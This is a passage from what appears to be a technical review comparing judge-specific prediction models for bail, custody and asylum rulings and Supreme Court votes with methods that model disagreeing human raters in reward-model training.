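Most of the thirteen judges also sat in a single court, for periods as short as four years. A model trained on Gargote's rulings therefore also learns about families, lawyers and customs in Lyon between 2011 and 2015. Five of the judges shared a court with at least one of the others, which allows a rough check. On these five judges' rulings, models trained on a colleague from the same court scored about three points higher on average than models trained on judges from other courts. So part of what looks specific to a judge probably comes from the court. Models trained on the judges' own rulings scored another four to six points higher than their colleagues' models, and that gap could come from the judges, the siblings or both.

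The recorded facts could also reveal the outcome. Zambrano chose facts that the parties would know before the ruling, but Llama extracted them from the finished judgment, after the judge had decided what to mention. Zambrano checked the outcomes Llama extracted against 500 hand-labelled rulings, but didn't check the other facts in the same way. The most suspect entries are those on each parent's fitness and behaviour, since a judge who is about to rule against a parent has a reason to discuss that parent's failings. Removing all these entries barely changed most scores, which suggests that they revealed little about the outcome.

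The practical facts, such as housing and working hours, are harder to dismiss. Removing them lowered the random forest's score for Inconel from 85 to 65 but left its score for Orillon about the same. Inconel may give more weight to practical matters, which would be a real difference in how the two judges decide. Or Inconel may mention a parent's housing mainly when it supports the result. A judge-specific model would learn either habit, but the writing habit wouldn't help anyone forecast a ruling that hasn't been written yet.

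The most useful facts were the parents' requests and the child's wishes. Without them, the pooled random forest's score fell from 79 to 61. French courts can't go beyond what the parties ask for, so part of every model's score comes from a rule that binds all judges.

### Bail magistrates as decision trees

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. At each hearing, a magistrate chooses between a personal bond, which releases the defendant without upfront payment, and a secured bond, which requires payment first. The 21 magistrates in the data heard 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 and granted a personal bond in 17.5% of them.

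Each magistrate's model is a decision tree that applies at most five yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger. Many different trees can fit the same decisions almost equally well. One might use age where another uses a medical condition, so no single tree should be treated as the magistrate's reasoning. Manchanda and colleagues therefore used a program that finds every small tree whose score is within 1% of the best, where the score combines the tree's errors with a penalty for complexity. Statisticians call this collection a Rashomon set. Each magistrate's set contained between 7 and 1,188 trees.

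The researchers then looked for decisions that every tree in a magistrate's set got wrong. These "unexplainable" cases made up about 18% of the total, and between 2% and 33% for individual magistrates. They removed these cases and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining ones. The new tree matched at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The researchers concluded that the magistrates generally behave like algorithms.

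Removing the cases that good trees get wrong is bound to make trees look accurate. If a magistrate granted one request in five at random, the best tree would predict "deny" every time and be right in 80% of cases. All the grants would count as unexplainable, and once they were removed, the tree would be right every time, even though the magistrate followed no rule. The real data are less extreme, since the ratio of grants to denials stayed about the same after the removal. But before the removal, only 4 of the 21 magistrates had a tree that matched at least 85% of their decisions. For the magistrate labelled Judge 4, the best tree was right in 66% of all cases, while the later tree was right in 92% of the cases that remained.

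Before the removal, the best trees for 13 of the magistrates had accuracies below 82.5%, the overall denial rate. This is partly because the researchers trained the trees to treat grants and denials as equally important, which makes a tree predict grants more often than the magistrate grants them. The study doesn't describe a held-out test set, so accuracy on new cases would probably be lower. The researchers say Judge 2's tree was overfitted, and it still got 23% of the remaining cases wrong.

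Manchanda and colleagues left out the unexplainable cases because they treat them as noise in the data and argue that they would distort any account of how magistrates decide. They read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and traced every one to an error on a form, to charges outside Harris County that the dataset lacked, or to details that the magistrate knew but the dataset didn't record. On one form, someone had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond.

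That argument is good for the form errors but much weaker for the missing details. In one pair of cases, both defendants faced the same charge of family assault. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate refused him a personal bond. The dataset doesn't record how violent an assault was, so the two cases looked alike in the data. The magistrate was exercising ordinary judgment, and a model that can't predict such decisions is missing part of how the magistrate decides.

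The hand reading also had no comparison group. Magistrates hear the facts of every case, so the paperwork for a correctly predicted decision probably also contains details that the dataset lacks. Reading 100 of those cases as well, without knowing which decisions the model had predicted correctly, would have shown whether missing information distinguishes the unexplainable cases. Nobody could use this filter in a forecast, because a case counts as unexplainable only after the magistrate has decided it.

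### Do the magistrates follow different rules?

To find out whether the magistrates resemble one another, the researchers applied each magistrate's trees to the others' cases. Judge 16's trees were wrong in about 6% of Judge 16's own cases and much more often in those of Judges 1 and 8. But the 6% is low partly because a filter had removed the decisions that all of Judge 16's trees got wrong. Before that, the best of these trees was wrong 17% of the time. The cases of Judges 1 and 8 had been filtered using their own trees, so some of the increase in error would appear even if all three magistrates followed the same rule. A few pairs still had similar error rates. Judge 2's trees had a typical error rate of 24% to 27% on both Judge 2's own cases and Judge 3's.

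The magistrates' cases also differ. Using only the facts of a case, a model correctly identified which of the 21 magistrates had heard it 12.7% of the time, against 4.8% by chance. The differences include the offences charged and the share of defendants whom the immigration authorities wanted held. A tree trained on one magistrate's decisions may predict another's badly because the cases are unlike those it was trained on.

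Manchanda and colleagues claim that Judges 4 and 9 disagree about 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. The two never decided the same case, so this figure compares the predictions of decision trees trained on each judge's rulings. Based on the reported statistics, the two sets of trees disagreed in about 56% of cases across all ages. Real magistrates who each granted 17.5% of requests could disagree in at most 35% of cases. The trees disagree more often because their training makes them predict too many grants.

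The most important facts varied between the magistrates' models, which is better evidence of pattern differences. Age was among the top fifteen for all 21 magistrates, the number of earlier warrants for 19, and the defendant being African American for 12. The researchers deliberately overfitted these models, so some of the variation is noise, but probably not all of it.

They also compared actual decisions in similar cases. They picked a case at random, then found a similar case before the same magistrate and another before a different one. Magistrates matched their own earlier or later decisions 76% of the time and each other's about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. (The 76% is itself slightly puzzling, because the caption of the chart of individual magistrates puts most of them at 60% to 70%.)

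For these magistrates, however, random guessing would not give 50%. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, point out that two people who each choose the same outcome 90% of the time will agree on 82% of cases even if their decisions are unrelated. If two magistrates each granted 17.5% of requests at random, the chance of agreement would be:

0.825² + 0.175² ≈ 0.71

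So the reported 55% is much lower than the agreement between two magistrates who ignored the cases entirely. It is hard to see how matching on similar facts could produce such low agreement.

A likely explanation is that the researchers chose equal numbers of grants and denials as starting cases. A second magistrate who granted 17.5% of requests at random would then match 17.5% of the grants and 82.5% of the denials, or 50% overall. However, the researchers report that the sampling was random and don't mention balancing the outcomes. Without balancing, two magistrates deciding independently would agree 55% of the time only if each granted about a third of requests, nearly twice the actual average.

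If the sampling was balanced, 76% is far above chance and 55% is slightly above it, so each magistrate would be consistent but very different from the others. If it wasn't, 76% is only five points better than chance. Even with balanced sampling, neither number would measure how often two magistrates agree about ordinary requests, most of which fail.

### Forecasting asylum decisions from the judge's name

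US immigration courts offer a more direct test, because the judge's name and the basic facts of a claim are on record long before the decision. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) trained random forests on different combinations of facts known when a case opens. They used about 600,000 records, in which judges had granted asylum 35% of the time.

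| What the model could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always guessing "denied") | 65% |
| Hearing identifier | 67% |
| Judge | 71% |
| Nationality, language and date of the opening notice | 72% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
| Judge, nationality and date of the opening notice | 78% |
| All facts known at the start | 82% |

The judge's name alone predicts about as well as the applicant's nationality, language and notice date together. A model that uses the name, nationality and notice date reaches 78% accuracy, about six points more than one that uses language instead of the name. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to adding a judge's identity while keeping everything else the same.

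Some of the six points are due to the court. A judge's name reveals where the case is heard, and 51% of claims succeeded in New York but only 23% in Florida. A model using only the hearing identifier, which probably stands for the location, scored 67%, so the name adds something beyond the place. It is unclear how much the name adds to a model that already uses location, nationality and date, because Dunn and colleagues give no result for those three without the judge. They also split the records at random instead of by date, so the scores may be too high.

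Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, split their data by time instead of at random. For each year, they trained a random forest on all earlier years and used it to predict that year's outcomes. Their data covered 492,903 hearings before 441 judges, who had denied about 75% of the claims. By 2013 the model was right 82% of the time.

One of the model's most important inputs was the judge's average grant rate, which included decisions the judge had not yet made. Chen and Eagel noticed this leakage and ran the model again without such inputs. Accuracy then averaged 79% across the years, while the original model got 78% of all cases right, so the leakage seems to have made little difference. In the new version, the judge's previous five decisions were among the most influential inputs. They are a rough measure of how lenient the judge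 has been lately, though they may also reflect a run of similar claims. But Chen and Eagel never removed all the information about judges to see how much accuracy would fall.

Testing on later years exposed a problem that a random split would have hidden. About 40% of their errors involved applicants of one nationality in a single court in the early 2000s. Chen and Eagel identify the country as Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and suggest that the war there was the cause.

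Other studies find that the judge matters in asylum cases. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) names the individual judge and the political climate as the two main influences unrelated to the claim. Zambrano describes a study by Claire Barale, Michael Rovatsos and Nehal Bhuta in which a model's F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8 when they kept only six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did. Much of that rise comes from the choice of judges, because a judge who nearly always reaches the same result is easy to predict. The study shows that a model can learn level differences between judges, but it doesn't show whether a model can learn pattern differences.

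Auerbach and Sobel are more sceptical about differences between judges. They compared immigration judges only with colleagues who could have received the same cases. In applications filed between 2007 and 2014, they found limited disparities and substantial potential agreement, though they could estimate only a range for the agreement because no two judges decided the same claim. Their result is compatible with the forecasting studies, since knowing which judge is deciding can improve a forecast by a few points even when two judges would agree about most claims.

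### A fair test

A fair test would combine two existing methods. Dunn and colleagues added the judge's name to other facts, and Chen and Eagel predicted later years from earlier ones. The combined test would train two versions of one model on the same past cases, decided by many judges, with the same facts taken from documents written before the decision. Both versions would be given the court and the date, but only one would be given the judge's name. Both would then predict the same later cases. Related cases, such as those of siblings, would be kept together in either the training set or the test set.

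Zambrano compared models trained on a few hundred rulings by the judge being predicted with models trained on thousands by other judges. Someone forecasting a real case would use both sets of rulings. A judge-specific model should therefore also learn from other judges' decisions, for example through partial pooling, which relies more on the group when a judge's own record is short.

Two more versions of the model would help to interpret the result. The third could receive only one fact about the judge, how often they had granted similar requests in the past. If it did as well as the version with the judge's name, the useful differences between judges would be mostly level differences. The fourth could receive names shuffled at random among the judges of each court. Any advantage it had over the version without names would have to come from a flaw in the test. Zambrano describes a similar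 precaution by Yuzhong Wang and colleagues, who built a measure of inconsistency between Chinese courts. They first tested it on copies of the same cases with the sentences raised or lowered by a known amount, to see whether it detected the change.

The test would need a lot of cases, because only those where the two versions disagree help show which predicts better. Suppose that knowing the judge changes the prediction in 100 of 1,000 test cases, and that the change is right 60 times and wrong 40 times. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but 100 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. At the same rate, the two versions would disagree on about six of Orillon's 63 test rulings. The immigration courts have hundreds of thousands of decisions, enough to detect a much smaller gain and to measure it separately for the busiest judges.

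## How can one model represent many different judges or raters?

One model can represent many judges if it has a shared part and a few added numbers for each judge. It can then capture both what judges have in common and how they differ, unlike separate models for each judge or a single pooled model. Statisticians developed many methods of this kind for exams and voting records, and reward models now use closely related formulas.

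### An offset for leniency

The simplest method adds a single number for each judge. A shared model turns the facts of case k into a score s_k, and judge j has a personal offset a_j:

P(judge j grants case k) = σ(s_k + a_j)

Here σ is the logistic function again. In an evenly balanced case, with a score of 0, a judge with an offset of 1 has a 73% chance of granting the request, and a judge with an offset of −1 has a 27% chance. In a strong case, with a score of 3, the chances are 98% and 88%, so leniency matters less. The formula can represent only level differences, so if one case has a higher score than another, every judge is more likely to grant the request in the higher-scoring case.

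The same number appears in models of people who give ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this formula to human and AI raters who score summaries on a five-point scale:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

Each summary has a quality, each rater has a severity, each aspect being scored has a difficulty, and each step from score c to c + 1 has a threshold. If an average rater is equally likely to give a summary 3 or 4, a rater who is one unit more severe and is choosing between those two scores gives the 4 27% of the time. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a similar model for people who judge how hateful a comment is.

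Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so each rater's offset cancels out. Differences in offset between raters therefore have no effect on which of two answers they prefer, although the same kind of difference between judges can decide an asylum case.

Offsets also can't be estimated from ratings alone if raters share no items. If one group of raters gives its answers an average of 70 out of 100 and another group gives different answers an average of 50, the first group may be more lenient, or it may have seen better answers. Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, describe the underlying problem for judges, which is that adding a constant to every judge's number and every case's number leaves the predictions unchanged.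 Developers can avoid this ambiguity by giving both groups some of the same answers, or by assigning answers at random, as some courts do with cases.

### How much to trust a short record

A judge who has granted 8 of 10 requests may be lenient or may have had a run of strong cases. Partial pooling combines the judge's own record with the group's rate, which counts as m extra cases:

estimated rate = (grants + m × group rate) / (cases + m)

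Suppose the group rate is 50% and counts as 20 cases, 10 of them granted. For the judge who granted 8 of 10 requests, the estimate is (8 + 10) / (10 + 20), or 60%. For a judge who granted 160 of 200, it is (160 + 10) / (200 + 20), or about 77%. Both judges granted 80% of requests, but the second judge's estimate stays closer to 80% because it is based on 200 of the judge's own cases.

The right value of m depends on how much judges really differ. If their true rates have a standard deviation of τ around a group rate p, a standard version of the method sets

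m = p(1 − p) / τ² − 1

When p is 50%, a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between judges gives an m of about 20. A standard deviation of 5 points gives an m of 99, and one of 20 points gives an m of about 5.

We can't observe τ directly, because luck also spreads out the judges' records. We usually calculate how much spread luck alone would produce and subtract it. With ten cases each, identical judges who grant half of all requests would have rates with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the observed standard deviation is 15 points, the estimate of τ is zero, and every judge gets the group rate. So with too few decisions per judge, partial pooling gives the same predictions as the pooled model. This helps avoid mistaking luck for differences between judges, but it doesn't show that the judges agree.

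Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the method to raters who score answers from 0 to 100. An ordinary reward model first scores each answer. Raj then fits a straight line for each rater, to convert the reward model's scores into that rater's own:

rater's score = slope × reward + offset

Some raters use the whole scale and others bunch their scores together, so each rater gets a separate slope. Partial pooling moves each rater's slope and offset towards the group average. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ² / (τ² + V), where V is its sampling variance, and the group average gets the rest. In the example of the two judges, the same rule gives their own records weights of one third and ten elevenths.

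On PRISM, the typical error was 25.5 points with one line for all raters, 23.7 when each rater was fitted separately, and 23.3 with Raj's method. The method didn't change which answers the model ranked higher, and Raj proves that an offset and a positive slope never can. They can still affect training, because some training methods use the size of the gap between two scores as well as which score is higher.

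Partial pooling assumes that the group average is a sensible first guess about a new judge, but the average is a poor guess for a very unusual judge. Suppose a judge who grants 97% of requests in the long run grants the first ten. With the same m of 20, the estimate is only 67%. After 194 grants in 200 cases, it is still 93%.

It can help to start each judge's estimate from the average of a more specific group. Bafumi and colleagues start each Supreme Court justice's estimate from an average that depends on the appointing president's party. Raters' demographics seem less useful. Raj compared the raters' slopes and offsets with six traits, including age, education and politics. After a correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

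### A multiplier for reliability

An offset cancels out when raters compare two answers, but a multiplier doesn't. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give all raters the same reward scores and vary how closely each rater's choices follow them:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(q × (r_A − r_B))

Here q is the rater's reliability. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, a rater with a q of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a rater with a q of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A rater with a q of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative q tends to pick the worse answer. A court version would describe judges who agree on which cases are strong but differ in how consistently they rule for the stronger side.

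Liu and colleagues calculate each rater's reliability, q, from traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models, so the model can use data from similar people to estimate q for a rater with very few labels. Training alternates between improving the rewards and the reliabilities. It also has to fix part of the formula for q in advance, because doubling every reward and halving every q would give the same predictions.

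The method assumes one correct ranking of the answers. On PRISM, it estimated that raters aged 55 to 64 and those somewhat familiar with language models were more reliable than the comparison groups. They may have been more careful, or their tastes may have been closer to the majority's. Someone who consistently prefers a different style also gets a low or negative q, and the model treats that difference in values as error. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they treat 42,306 comparisons as independent although only about 1,500 people made them.

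### Judges and cases on one line

Ideal-point models place judges and cases on a common scale, usually from liberal to conservative. Bafumi and colleagues use this formula for Supreme Court justices:

P(justice j votes conservatively in case k) = σ(c_k × (a_j − b_k))

Each justice has a position a_j on a left–right scale, and each case has a position b_k, the point at which a justice would be equally likely to vote either way. The multiplier c_k measures how closely the votes in a case follow that scale. If c_k is 1, a justice 2.4 units to the right of the case has a 92% chance of voting conservative, and if c_k is zero, every justice has a 50% chance. The model estimates all these numbers together from the votes, so justices who often vote the same way get similar positions.

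If the multiplier c_k is 1 in every case, a judge's position is just a leniency offset. *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Martin and Quinn, 2002) uses a similar formula but predicts votes to reverse, which are conservative in some cases and liberal in others. The multiplier is positive when a vote to reverse is conservative and negative when it is liberal. A conservative justice is therefore more likely than a liberal one to reverse in some cases and less likely in others. This lets a single number per justice represent differences in which cases justices vote to reverse, but only when those differences follow the left–right scale.

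Martin and Quinn, who also worked on the 2002 forecasting contest, wanted to know whether justices' views change. They let each justice's position drift from one term to the next:

position this term = position last term + random step

The researchers choose the variance of the steps in a justice's position from one term to the next. A variance of zero keeps the position fixed for a whole career, and with a very large variance each term is estimated separately. Anything in between partially pools the terms, because each term's estimate borrows from the terms around it. The researchers chose 0.1 for nearly all of the 29 justices who served between the 1953 and 1999 terms. Harry Blackmun moved the furthest, from well right of centre to being one of the Court's most liberal members. Several justices still showed clear trends with a variance of 0.01, but with 0.001 the estimated positions were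 fairly flat over time. The Martin-Quinn Scores website publishes new estimates every year.

A rater's severity can drift as they work through the items, but most rater models assume it stays the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets it change over time.

These models have trouble estimating the positions of extreme justices, such as William Douglas, the most liberal justice in the data. In a version with fixed positions, Martin and Quinn's estimate for Douglas was about twelve times as uncertain as their estimate for Potter Stewart, a moderate. If a justice is to the left of almost every case, his votes show that he is far to the left but not how far. Douglas also heard few cases late in his career, so Martin and Quinn had to reduce his drift variance to 0.001 to get a stable estimate.

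Bafumi and colleagues used a model that kept every justice's position fixed. It made over a third more errors on Douglas than expected if its assumptions were right. Bafumi and colleagues suggest that he was hard to place because no other justice was further left. The model made over 50% more errors than expected on Hugo Black, whose views changed a lot during his career.

### Predicting a vote from the other votes

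A single line can't describe a justice who sides with some colleagues on federalism and others on civil rights. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, sort the justices into groups and the cases into groups instead. For each pairing of a group of justices with a group of cases, they estimate the chance of a vote for the petitioner as

(votes for the petitioner + 1) / (all votes + 2)

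This method again uses partial pooling, pulling each estimate toward 50% by adding two made-up votes, one for each side. If a group of justices has cast 9 of 10 votes for the petitioner in one group of cases, the estimated chance of another vote for the petitioner is 10/12, or 83%. Nobody knows the right groups in advance, so the method averages over many possible groupings and gives more weight to those that fit the voting record.

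Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested a method that predicts one justice's vote using the other eight votes in the case. Those eight votes help identify the kind of case, and the Court's record shows how the ninth justice votes in such cases. On up to 150 cases from each line-up of justices between 1953 and 2004, the method was 83% accurate, compared with 71% for assuming that the justice would join the majority of the other eight.

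They then shuffled the votes within each case, which kept the tally but removed any voting alliances. Both methods now got 71% right. The extra 12 percentage points on the real votes must therefore come from stable patterns in who votes with whom.

The gap is even larger in 5–4 cases, at 77% against 28%, because the majority rule is bound to do badly there. If the missing justice was one of the four, the others split 5–3 and the rule picks the wrong side. If the justice was one of the five, the others split 4–4 and the rule has to guess. The rule is therefore right half the time for five of the nine justices and never for the other four, which averages to 28%. Guessing every vote at random would score 50%, so 77% is still impressive.

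Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe their method as more accurate than the legal experts of 2002, but the experts made their predictions without seeing any votes in the case. Without those votes, the method has no evidence about which group the case belongs to and can use only each justice's general tendencies. Ideal-point models have the same limitation because they estimate b_k and c_k from the votes in that case. Both methods can estimate how an absent justice would have voted, but neither can forecast a new case unless the case's group or parameters come from another source.

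Similar methods could fill in a rater's missing choice on a pair that other raters have already compared. They can't provide a reward for training a chatbot, because the chatbot keeps producing new answers that nobody has rated.

### Shared components of a reward

Reward models avoid this problem by calculating an answer's numbers from its text. In a shared-component model, a neural network gives each answer several scores, φ_1 to φ_K, and each rater has a weight for every score:

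rater j's reward = w_j1 × φ_1 + … + w_jK × φ_K

Here is an invented example with two components and two raters.

| | Detail | Brevity | Rater 1 (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Rater 2 (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| Answer B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.30 | 2.05 |

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers A, which is 60% for Rater 1 and 25% for Rater 2. The model is close to an ideal-point model with several dimensions, with the raters' weights in place of the justices' positions and the differences between the answers' scores in place of the numbers for each case.

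Training fits the components and the weights together, using many raters' choices. The components rarely come with names, though a researcher might later add labels such as "detail" and "brevity". *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes using one such method, LoRe, to build reward models for the members of a simulated jury. To add a new rater, developers can keep the components fixed and estimate only that rater's weights. With eight components whose weights add up to 1, they would estimate seven numbers instead of retraining a network.

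Even seven numbers are a lot to learn from a few choices. In April 2026, Lee and colleagues published a variational version, which estimates a probability distribution for each rater's tastes instead of a single point. A network converts each of the rater's past choices into a position on a shared map of tastes, with a variance that represents how uncertain the position is. The method averages these positions, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance, so more certain positions count for more. The components also have positions on the map, and those nearest the rater get the most weight.

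The method also moves predictions closer to 50% when the components disagree about a pair. It divides the expected difference in reward by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the components' differences under the rater's weights. Suppose a third rater weights detail and brevity equally, and answer A is 1 point ahead on detail and 2 points behind on brevity. The expected difference is −0.5 and v is 2.25, so the adjustment raises the predicted chance that this rater prefers A from 38% to 41%.

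That makes sense if the weights are equal because the model has little information about the rater. But someone who has shown in hundreds of choices that they value detail and brevity equally gets the same adjustment. On PRISM, the full method was right less than two percentage points more often than a single pooled reward model.

Shared components can also fail for a rater unlike anyone in the training group. In Lee and colleagues' version, as in LoRe, no weight can be negative, so if every component scores A above B, the model predicts that everyone prefers A. A rater who dislikes what all the components reward can label thousands of pairs without changing that prediction. Only changing the components can fix this. A court model with the same structure would fail in the same way for a judge who cared about something no earlier judge had considered.

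### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can also adapt to a new person without storing weights for them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, some of a person's past choices along with a new pair of options. The weights stay the same for everyone, and only the examples change. The closest court equivalent is to give a language model a judge's earlier rulings and ask how the judge would rule in a new case.

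In the simplified transformer that they analyse, each past choice counts as a vote:

score = average of (choice × similarity to the new pair)

The choice is +1 or −1, and training determines which features make two pairs similar. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability.

Sun and colleagues prove that this simplified model stays wrong about some people no matter how many choices it receives. For example, suppose the two answers in every pair differ only by one unit of formality. Someone whose weight on formality is 1 picks the more formal answer 73% of the time. If we count that answer as +1 and the other as −1, their average choice is 0.46. Someone with a weight of 4 picks the more formal answer 98% of the time, for an average of 0.96. Multiplying these averages by 2.16 gives the correct weight for the first person but a weight of about 2.1 for the second, so the model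 predicts that the second person will pick the more formal answer 89% of the time instead of 98%.

The paper concludes that adapting to new people from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", but the proof covers only the simplified transformer. In the example, the choices contain enough information to adapt to the second person, who picks the formal answer 98% of the time. The log-odds of that rate give the correct weight of 4. Still, a real transformer also had trouble. In a simulation, the language model GPT-2 was right 93% of the time for people like those in its training data and 69% for people unlike them.

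One solution is to add response times, on the theory that people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the model of decision-making behind this approach, the strength of a preference is half the average choice divided by the average time. Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar people to 88% in a simulation.

In data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy for people outside the training group from 58% to 61% with four examples and from 63% to 71% with sixteen. The benefit may be smaller for chatbot answers, because raters spend much of their time reading. Court timings could also be misleading. The Israeli parole boards took longer over favourable rulings, but that is weak evidence of how strongly they felt.

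In-context adaptation can handle changing tastes simply by replacing old examples with recent ones. Lee and colleagues leave changing tastes to future work, and Raj's lines and Liu and colleagues' reliabilities don't change over time either. But discarding old examples without replacing them can reduce accuracy. In the food data, with response times included, going from sixteen examples to eight lowered accuracy for unfamiliar people from 71% to 67%. Dropping the older half is therefore worthwhile only if the person's tastes have changed enough to make those examples misleading. Martin and Quinn faced the same trade-off when they chose how far a justice could drift in a year.

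## What does a reward model learn when its raters disagree?

Modelling raters separately helps only if they disagree for lasting reasons. In public datasets, several people often judge the same pair of answers, so we can measure how often they disagree. But researchers rarely ask one person to judge the same pair twice, so it is harder to tell how much of that disagreement would last.

### How often raters disagree

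*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each of about 12,000. Raters preferred opposite answers, at least one of them strongly, in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The first public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so anyone training on it saw more agreement than the raters actually had.

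Agreement also depends on how different the two answers are. *TaP* (2025) reports that human raters agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent with themselves than the *TaP* raters were with each other, probably because their pairs were harder to tell apart. They repeated 74% of their choices when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

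If someone repeats 68% of their choices, the noise ceiling for a model of that person is between 68% and 80%. With so few comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by ten points. The same formula works for two different raters. If they agree on 80% of pairs, the ceiling for a pooled model predicting individual choices is between 80% and 89%.

### Taste, values, attention and guidelines

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on and listed possible causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, listed for 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting was listed for 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts for 20% and 22%. Factual errors and other faults, which some raters may have missed, were listed for 14% and 24%. Values mattered more in MultiPref, where 16% of the disagreements involved safety and 20% involved two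 different ways of refusing a request.

The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. For example, they could see that one answer was much longer, but not whether that was why a rater rejected it.

Some ratings may not reflect any preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines people in PRISM who rated the same thing more than once. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, 136 got scores at least 15 points apart. The true rate may be higher, because the average gap across all 683 pairs was 24 points, which is hard to reconcile with only a fifth of them differing by 15 or more.

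Ghafouri and colleagues report that even raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent, which suggests that inattention isn't the full explanation. They classified 57% of the inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM items as cases where the rater had no real opinion. In another 32%, the rater seemed to form a view on the spot, and could have formed a different one by noticing something else. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive.

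Raters can also disagree because the guidelines are ambiguous. If the instructions ask for the more "helpful" answer, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Each can be consistent, so asking them to rate the same answers again wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. A rater-specific model could learn all three interpretations, but clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

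*Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Developers who try to remove the random part may also remove some of the systematic part. In PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half had given harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Someone who rates nearly everything close to the maximum of 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may exclude raters partly for being lenient.

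### One score for a divided group

Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A pooled reward model fits their choices best by scoring A 0.2 higher than B, since σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55. It then predicts A for everyone and gets 55% of individual choices right. Training it on more raters from the same population wouldn't improve that accuracy. A perfect rater-specific model would get every choice right if the raters were consistent.

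The small lead at least records that people are divided. Developers often lose this information by replacing the individual choices with the majority's choice before training. The data then contain only a win for A, and training keeps increasing A's lead.

Training on every individual choice instead of only the majority choice doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models both ways and checked whether pairs that divided raters got smaller leads than pairs they agreed on. They measured this with AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller lead than a randomly chosen agreed pair. On MultiPref, the AUC was 0.46 for the model trained on majority choices and 0.44 for the model trained on all choices, both slightly worse than guessing (0.5). One likely reason is that a reward model has to estimate the lead from the text, and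 a long answer and a short one may get very different scores whether or not people agree about which is better.

Conflicting choices can also push a model towards superficial features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led the models to rely on cues such as text format.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

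With three or more answers, a pooled model's ranking may not match the majority's preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The last column below shows the scores a Bradley–Terry model would learn from these preferences, with blue's score set to zero.

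| Answer | Preferred to red | Preferred to blue | Preferred to green | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 40% | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Blue | 60% | – | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Green | 0% | 40% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

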